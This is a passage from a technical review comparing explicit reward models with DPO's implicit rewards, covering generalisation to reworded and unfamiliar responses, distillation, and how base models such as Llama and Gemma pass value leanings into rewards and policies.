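| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
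| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model had an average accuracy of 0.665 on the three reworded test sets, compared with 0.602 for the implicit reward. On mathematics and code, the implicit reward was more accurate, at 0.720 compared with 0.621. The researchers interpret this as support for their account, since new wording reduced the implicit reward's accuracy but new subjects did not.

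The chat results support it less clearly than these averages suggest, because the implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on the original test responses. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by nearly the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit. Because the implicit reward started closer to 0.5, it lost a larger share of its advantage over guessing, 46% against 26%. But translation changes the tokens even more than paraphrasing does, and the explicit reward lost more from it on either measure. Translation into French lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already count as a change of wording, because they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That would explain the gap on the original responses, but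 not why it shrinks in translation.

The explicit and implicit rewards differ much more on mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, both ranked about 97% of its test pairs correctly. On the mathematical pairs in RewardBench, which the researchers treat as familiar material in different wording, the explicit reward ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit reward 51.5%. This is their strongest evidence from real data that an implicit reward can learn a preference but fail to apply it to new wording.

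However, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters are unlikely to learn from 1,000 examples how to check mathematical solutions with 98.8% accuracy. More likely, the correct solutions in both datasets share some feature of style that the hidden representations capture well. If so, the explicit reward is better than the implicit reward at following a cue across changes of wording, whether or not the cue is related to correctness.

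### Where the implicit reward did better

The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects is also uneven. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 22 points more accurate than the explicit reward on RewardBench's mathematical pairs, where the explicit reward was barely better than guessing, but the two tied on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, both rewards had accuracies below 0.5 on every version of UltraFeedback. Code was the only subject on which the implicit reward was more accurate with both training sets, by 8 and 14 points.

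One possible reason is that DPO partly sharpens the distribution that the base model already had, making likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. Suppose that after a prefix $p$ the trained policy is

$$\pi_\theta(v\mid x,p) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,p)^{1+a}$$

for some positive $a$. If two programs are identical up to one token, where one has $v$ and the other has $v'$, the difference in implicit reward at that token is

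$$\beta a\,\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,p)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v'\mid x,p)\big]$$

The implicit reward would then be higher for whichever token the base model assigned a higher probability. A base model trained on a lot of code often assigns the correct token a higher probability, so what it learned about code could affect the reward even though the preference data contained only chat. Consistent with this, both kinds of reward gave the two programs in a pair unusually similar scores, which suggests that the programs differ in only a few places. If this speculative explanation is right, the implicit reward's accuracy on code depends directly on the base model.

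Length could also affect accuracy, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training lowers log-probabilities by an average of 0.02 per token, a solution of 100 tokens has a log ratio of −2 and one of 300 tokens has −6. The reward would then rank the shorter solution higher based on length alone. This would raise accuracy on a test set where the correct solutions are usually shorter and lower it on one where they are usually longer.

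The generative reward model helps locate the cause because it also uses next-token probabilities, but only after processing the complete response. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 0.714 on the original responses and 0.667 on paraphrases, close to the explicit reward model's scores. On the mathematical pairs in RewardBench, it scored 0.497, again close to the explicit reward model and far below the implicit reward's 0.737. The implicit reward's weakness in chat and its strength in mathematics therefore both seem to come from scoring the response's own tokens.

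Differences of a few points are less certain than the reported precision suggests. Each test set had only 200 pairs, so a single accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. All models and runs used the same pairs, so averaging across models or runs does not remove this error. Differences of 10 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two rewards in a pair are, and a larger gap makes reinforcement learning easier. Razin and colleagues divided the average gap by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test set. On UltraFeedback, the result was 1.01 for the explicit reward and 0.81 for the implicit one. The comparison is imperfect because neither reward has a common zero point across prompts, and arbitrary shifts between prompts increase the standard deviation, which reduces the measured gap.

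### Why the two studies disagree about familiar data

The studies disagree on whether implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones even on data like their training data. On UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward was more accurate by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B and 2.6 with Gemma-7B, but found no difference with Mistral-7B. Razin and colleagues found that the explicit reward was more accurate in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 10.6 points.

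The most obvious difference is the amount of data. Lin and colleagues trained on at least 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while the later study by Razin and colleagues used 2,000. Lin and colleagues went through the data once for the explicit reward and twice for the implicit one, whereas Razin and colleagues went through it five times and fitted more than 99% of the training pairs. With so few pairs repeated so often, a reward that relies on particular words could easily memorise them.

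A gap that closes with more data is consistent with the view that implicit rewards take more comparisons to learn. It is equally consistent with the token-level account, because a larger dataset expresses the same preferences in more ways. A fixed limit on expressible rewards fits less well, because more data would not remove it. However, neither study varied only the number of pairs, so differences in base model, learning rate and $\beta$ could also contribute. Razin and colleagues did try other learning rates and values of $\beta$ with Llama-3.1-8B, and the pattern of results stayed the same.

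### Is there a trend with size or model family?

The two Gemma models give the clearest comparison of sizes. Averaged over the three training sets, the implicit reward's accuracy on data from other sources rose from 60.3% with Gemma-2B to 66.1% with Gemma-7B. The explicit reward's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.5%, so the gap shrank from 3.7 points to 1.4. The implicit reward on the larger model was more accurate than the explicit reward on the smaller one. A developer who wants to improve on an implicit reward may gain as much from a better base model as from switching to an explicit reward.

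Model size alone does not explain the gap. Mistral-7B has about as many parameters as Gemma-7B, but its gap was 3.2 points, nearly as wide as Gemma-2B's. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, the explicit reward's lead in held-out likelihood was 0.067 with Pythia-1.4B and 0.065 with Pythia-2.8B, so doubling the model's size barely changed the lead. Models of different sizes may also differ in their training data.

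Razin and colleagues plot the results for individual base models as bar charts and tabulate only the averages, but the number of wins roughly indicates how far the models agree. Each test involved three runs for each of six models, giving 18 comparisons, and they counted differences within one point as ties.

| Test set, after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
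| UltraFeedback | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| RewardMATH | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| RewardBench, code | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The explicit reward kept its lead on the original and paraphrased chat responses with every base model, across all three families and an eightfold range of sizes. The mathematical results vary more between base models. A single base model can account for at most three of the explicit reward's four wins on RewardBench, so at least two of the six models departed from the average.

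Nobody can separate the effect of model size from that of model family, because one study used two sizes of Gemma and one Mistral model, and the other used six models with different pretraining. The evidence also covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters. The Gemma results hint that the gap narrows in larger models. If it does, the averages here overstate the disadvantage for current models, but the Pythia results show no sign of this narrowing.

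### What benchmarks of public DPO models can show

A benchmark can compute the implicit rewards of the many released DPO models without any new training. *RMGAP* does this for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO and compares the results with those of explicit reward models, two of which also derive from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Kind of reward | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy in picking the best of several responses |
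|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Explicit | 61.9% | 38.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 68.0% | 46.6% |

The DPO model trails the best Llama-based reward model by almost 13 points, and its accuracy is similar in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. That gap is several times the average in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but it does not measure how much accuracy the log-ratio form loses, because Tulu's developers used different data from Skywork's and trained their model to write answers rather than score them. Even two Skywork versions whose base models share a size and family differ by more than 3 points. The result is better evidence of how accurate a public DPO model is when a developer uses it off the shelf as a judge.

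When the reference model is unpublished, the usual workaround, described in *Reward Auditor*, is to set its probability to 1 for every response. The score is then $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which also reflects how likely each response was under the base model. This puts long answers at a disadvantage. For example, a good answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a total of −50, so it scores below a poor answer of 50 tokens with an average of −0.6, which has a total of −30. A low benchmark score obtained this way may reflect the missing reference model more than the quality of the reward DPO learned.

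### Rewards for single steps and tokens

An implicit reward has one practical advantage that rankings of whole responses don't measure. Because it is a sum over tokens, it automatically supplies a score for every part of a response. In mathematics, such step-by-step scores are called process rewards. Collecting human labels for each step is laborious, but DPO-style training needs to know only whether the final answer was right. The reward for a step that runs from token $i$ to token $j$ is then

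$$\beta\sum_{k=i}^{j}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

If the policy is optimal, this equals the change in the value of the text so far, so it measures how much the step improved the reference model's prospects. In the earlier maths example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, choosing the right method has a reward of 0.42 for the weaker base model and 0.02 for the stronger one. The calculation that follows has rewards of 0.39 and 0.04 respectively. Two developers with identical outcome labels but different base models would therefore get quite different process rewards for the same correct solution, and each set of rewards would be accurate for its own base model.

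Razin and colleagues point out that an explicit reward model can also score unfinished responses, by applying its linear layer to the hidden representation after each step. But the usual training loss depends only on the final score, so the intermediate scores may not be meaningful. The implicit reward has a clear interpretation only when the policy is optimal. A trained policy can rank whole responses correctly while assigning reward to the wrong steps, as in the couplets where all the reward fell on the final word.

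*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses token-level implicit rewards to help a weaker model supervise a stronger one. It relies on the implicit reward having the same form as contrastive decoding, which generates text by favouring tokens to which one model assigns more probability than another. The paper reports that text generated from the contrast between an aligned model and its reference model is a better training signal. This role suits the implicit reward because it guides generation token by token and does not have to rank finished answers from unknown sources. The implicit reward can be useful there even if it ranks answers less accurately than an explicit reward model.

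### Training an implicit reward to match an explicit one

If the log-ratio form were the whole problem, a better training target would not help much, because the reward would still have the same form. Reward-model distillation offers a partial test. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first train an explicit reward model $r$ and then train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the explicit model's differences:

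$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

Suppose the explicit reward model scores one response 0.8 higher than another. The distillation loss is zero when the implicit margin is also 0.8, and it rises if the margin grows to 2. The same increase in margin lowers the DPO loss from 0.37 to 0.13.

Fisch and colleagues prove that when every training pair has one label and no response appears in two pairs, a sufficiently flexible policy can minimise DPO's loss by giving all the rejected responses a probability close to zero. The chosen responses need only some positive probability, however small, so nearly all the rest can go to responses outside the data. They give the example of a model that ignores word order. If it learns to prefer "very good" to "good good", it raises the score of "very" and lowers that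 of "good". The phrase "very very" then has a higher implicit reward than "very good", and "very good" itself becomes less likely.

Distillation has a guarantee similar to DPO's. If the training pairs cover all possible responses and the policy can be any distribution, the policy that minimises the loss is the one RLHF would find for the explicit reward. The pairs need no preference labels, and the explicit reward model can be much larger than the policy. A developer can therefore get the reward from a stronger base model without deploying that model.

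To test the method, the researchers trained PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts. They relabelled the data with a separate reward model, whose preferences they treated as correct, and selected training sets in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time. The separate model tended to favour longer summaries, so training sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. When longer summaries won at most half the time, every version of distillation produced better policies than DPO. Distilling from an ensemble of five explicit reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, generally worked best in these cases. Distilling from one reward model worked best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time.

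Distillation's advantage over DPO nearly vanished on data with no artificial bias. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the distilled policy beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.6% of comparisons, and the DPO policy beat it in 64.2%. When distillation and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The ensemble did slightly better, winning 49.7% of its comparisons with DPO and losing 46.9%.

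These results suggest that the log-ratio form is not the only obstacle. The distilled policies had an implicit reward of the same form, from the same base model, and still did better when the preference data were misleading. The difference was in the training target, which used finite differences in reward instead of yes-or-no labels and, in the ensemble, added reward models that did not share the data's bias. But Fisch and colleagues judged the policies by the quality of their summaries, so we can't tell from these results whether the distilled reward ranks paraphrases or unfamiliar responses as accurately as the explicit reward model it came from.

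The token-level account predicts that distilling an explicit reward model into the policy would not fix the implicit reward's weaker generalisation if distillation uses only the original preference pairs. The explicit reward model scores those responses more accurately, but the policy still has to extend the scores to new wording through its token probabilities. Because distillation needs no human labels, a developer could also have the explicit reward model score paraphrases, translations and the policy's own answers, and train the policy on those scores. The implicit reward would then not have to generalise as far, but the developer would have to train the separate reward model that DPO was meant to avoid.

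## Whether the base model's values carry over into the reward

Two rewards with the same ranking accuracy can still differ on questions that have no correct answer and that the preference data barely cover. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences between reward models built on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models, and found that the base model affects which values an explicit reward model favours. They did not test rewards learned through DPO, which divides out the base model's probabilities, so their result may not carry over to it.

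### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The study uses exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues introduced the method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

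To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. In this larger test they scored only the listed words, because scoring a whole vocabulary for every prompt and model takes too much computation.

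When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is evidence that the models weren't simply giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks are normally distributed, a difference of 0.4 means a random draw from the higher group ranks above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

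The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

A second word list covered five moral concerns. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for the words themselves rather than a value.

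The ten models differ in size as well as base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The log ratio between two base models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the base models by computing the log-probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher for the best thing, Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions showed the same reversal, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

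They also expressed the difference between the two base models as a reward. By the representation theorem, any two distributions that give every response a positive probability define a reward for which the second is the best policy when the first is the reference model:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

If $\pi_1$ is Gemma and $\pi_2$ is Llama, this reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained either model with it. It has the same form as DPO's implicit reward but contains no human preferences.

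In practice, meaningless tokens dominate the raw ratio. If one model gives such a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. A plausible answer whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has a log ratio of only 0.9. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac12\,(\pi_1+\pi_2)\,(\log\pi_2-\log\pi_1)$$

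The plausible answer now scores 0.32 and the meaningless token almost exactly zero. To check the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and compared it with the original model. Those ten words received the ten highest scores.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, and the marker for bold type had the lowest, at −0.51. The models therefore differed about as much on a formatting token as on these two words. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap nearly always grew with model size.

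This is weaker evidence than 21 separate confirmations, because the pairs combine only ten models and all answer the same prompt. The weighting may also explain part of the gap's growth with model size. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and one from 0.3 to 0.9 have the same log ratio, but their weighted scores are 0.22 and 0.66. If larger models concentrate more probability on a single answer, the gap widens even when the ratio stays the same.

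### How much remained after training on the same preferences

The results so far don't separate the base model's influence from that of the training data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own explicit reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings. They used either Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, or subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. They trained small adapters and left the rest of each network unchanged.

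With Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first measurement, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over roughly the next 3,000 steps and then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model communion words such as "families", but the gap did not close.

More data helped, and from the runs with different amounts of data, the researchers estimate that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference. But every run went through its data twice, so the run with 13,000 pairs had only about 1,600 training steps, while the run with 106,000 pairs had about 13,000 steps. The smaller runs may have stopped too early. The plateau in the Skywork run counts against this explanation, since more than 5,000 further steps on the same data did not narrow the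 gap.

The memorable words from the earlier result did not reappear in these runs. At the end of training on Skywork, the Gemma-based model's highest-scoring answers were variants of "Wonder" and "sonder", followed by "Possibility". The Llama-based model ranked "LOVE" second and had no form of "Freedom" in its top five. The families differ in their tendency across a list of words, and the score of any single word is a poor guide to that difference.

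The difference was more persistent in an exploratory test with a third model family. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on Skywork and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

Evidence from two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, suggests that some training methods preserve the difference between base models. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind both. It adds a scoring layer but keeps the base model's output layer for text, which must still predict the responses well during training. On one base model and 400,000 pairs, the method raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness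 from 73.4% to 79.8%. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The method keeps the hidden representations close to what the base model learned, which may both improve accuracy on new data and preserve the base model's leanings. A controlled comparison would have to confirm this, because the two versions were finished products. One variant of the method uses the DPO loss to preserve the text output, but the Gemma version's model card on Hugging Face shows that it started from the variant with a supervised fine-tuning loss. In both variants, the reward comes from the added scoring layer.

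There is little independent replication so far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five explicit reward models. It included three from a single training pipeline, built on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, to reveal differences between base models. It reports problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a bias towards the styles of particular models. These results support the general concern that reward models pick up more than quality, but the study did not test agency and communion.

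### What DPO divides out

All the trained reward models in Christian and colleagues' study were explicit, so any conclusion about DPO's implicit reward is an inference from their results. Because an explicit reward model scores hidden representations that the base model has already organised, it can inherit their structure. How this produces a preference for agency or communion is unknown, and the researchers say that finding out would require tools for examining the network's internals.

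The log ratio between Llama and Gemma doesn't fill this gap. Suppose DPO trains Llama, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the trained policy. Its log ratio to Gemma splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{Llama}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}}$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, the first part is the ordinary DPO reward, which is zero when training starts. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second part, which is what Christian and colleagues measured before weighting.

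The policy can inherit a bias from the base model even if the reward doesn't, because the policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and two base models give different odds of "Love" over "Freedom". DPO gives both models the same reward, which is 0.1 higher for "Love". That multiplies each model's odds by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or 2.72, so their odds still differ.

| | Base model A | Base model B |
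|---|---|---|
| Odds of "Freedom" to "Love" before training | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Learned reward advantage of "Love" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Odds of "Freedom" to "Love" after training | 1.47 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 |
| Share of "Love" among the two answers | 40% | 92% |
| Reward difference that would make the odds even | 0.139 in favour of "Love" | 0.139 in favour of "Freedom" |

If a developer used the two rewards to label new preference pairs, both would rank these two words the same way, but the policies would still give different answers most of the time. To make both policies neutral, the developer would need rewards of opposite sign, and at least one would not match what the judges prefer.

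The base model's odds matter less when the judges agree more strongly. A reward difference of 0.139 corresponds to a majority of only 53.5%, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, a slightly larger majority for "Love" makes it the more likely answer under both models. If three quarters of judges prefer "Love", the reward difference is 1.10, and at the same $\beta$ the odds change by a factor of about 59,000. With $\beta$ at 0.5, overturning odds of 4 to 1 takes a majority of more than two thirds. The base model's values should therefore survive in the policy mainly where judges are almost evenly split, or where the preference data contain no information relevant to the question.

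In two-stage RLHF, the base model's values can enter twice, through the reward model and through the initial policy. If the reward model has inherited a bias of 0.05 towards "Freedom", then at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy's odds of "Freedom" are 1.65 times what they would be with an accurate reward, in addition to any bias in the initial policy. If a developer builds the reward model and the policy on different model families, the two biases may partly cancel.

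### What trained policies show

The two main studies of values during preference training measured policies, not rewards, but their results fit this division. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect. For example, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. DPO with UltraFeedback then changed none of the shares tabulated for three topics by more than 13 points. The chosen and rejected responses in such datasets usually take similar positions, so they provide little basis for learning a reward that favours one position over another. The policy therefore keeps roughly the same odds of taking each position as it had after fine-tuning.

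They also made a dataset in which the two responses to each prompt took opposite positions. DPO amplified the preferred position when the fine-tuned Llama model already leaned towards it, but moved the policy only part of the way when the preferred position was the unpopular one. The odds example predicts this if DPO learned about the same reward margin in both cases.

Bhatia and colleagues instead suggest that the training signal is strongest when the reference model already finds the preferred response likely. The gradient formula doesn't directly support this, since every pair starts with a weight of one half. They also report that smaller values of $\beta$ kept the policy closer to the reference model, the opposite of what the closed-form solution predicts. One possible reason is that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a small value can slow training, although many optimisers largely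 correct for this.

A second study compared base models more directly. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two preference datasets, with DPO and with PPO. They asked the models how a speaker would describe, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. With both datasets and both methods, Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models still differed afterwards.

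The PPO runs separate the two kinds of bias. All four used the same explicit reward model, ArmoRM, one of the six Llama-based models that Christian and colleagues tested. A difference between rewards therefore can't explain why the Qwen and Llama policies still differed. The DPO runs don't allow this conclusion, because each learned its own implicit reward.

Murthy and colleagues' results are also a reason not to assign each model family a fixed set of values. In their study, Qwen generally gave less weight than Llama to making the listener feel good, yet the Qwen-based reward model in Christian and colleagues' study preferred words about relationships. Both results can be correct, because the tests measure different things on models of different sizes, but we can't infer how a policy treats its listener from a reward model's preferences among single words, or the reverse.

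### How the base model's values could still reach a DPO reward

The reward that DPO training adds can still depend on the base model. Under the conditions of Razin and colleagues' theorem, "Freedom" and "Love" would keep equal rewards if neither occurred as a response in the training data, so the reward wouldn't reflect any preference the base model had between them. When training updates the whole network, their rewards can differ, and the base model's unembedding matrix affects which word gains, though that word needn't be the one the base model preferred.

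If DPO partly sharpens the base model's distribution, the implicit reward would follow the base model's preferences. Sharpening might also explain the implicit reward's good results on code. Suppose training raises every probability to the power 1.2 and rescales. With $\beta$ at 0.1, base model A's 4 to 1 odds for "Freedom" over "Love" give "Freedom" a reward advantage of 0.028, and base model B's opposite odds give "Love" the same advantage. These margins correspond to predicted majorities of less than 51%, so they would hardly affect the likelihood of held-out preferences. But the two rewards would rank the words in opposite orders, so a developer who used them only to pick the better answer would get opposite labels.

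The base model's values enter the reward directly when the score has no reference model. This happens when a benchmark scores a public DPO model whose reference model is unavailable. It also happens by design in SimPO, a variant of DPO that Bhatia and colleagues also tested, where the reward is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. For one-token answers and $\beta = 0.1$, base model A would start with a reward 0.139 higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", before any preference training. If we scored the trained policies in the table this way, the reward would still be 0.04 higher for "Freedom" with the policy from base model A, and 0.24 higher for "Love" with the policy from base model B, although both policies had learned the same preference for "Love".
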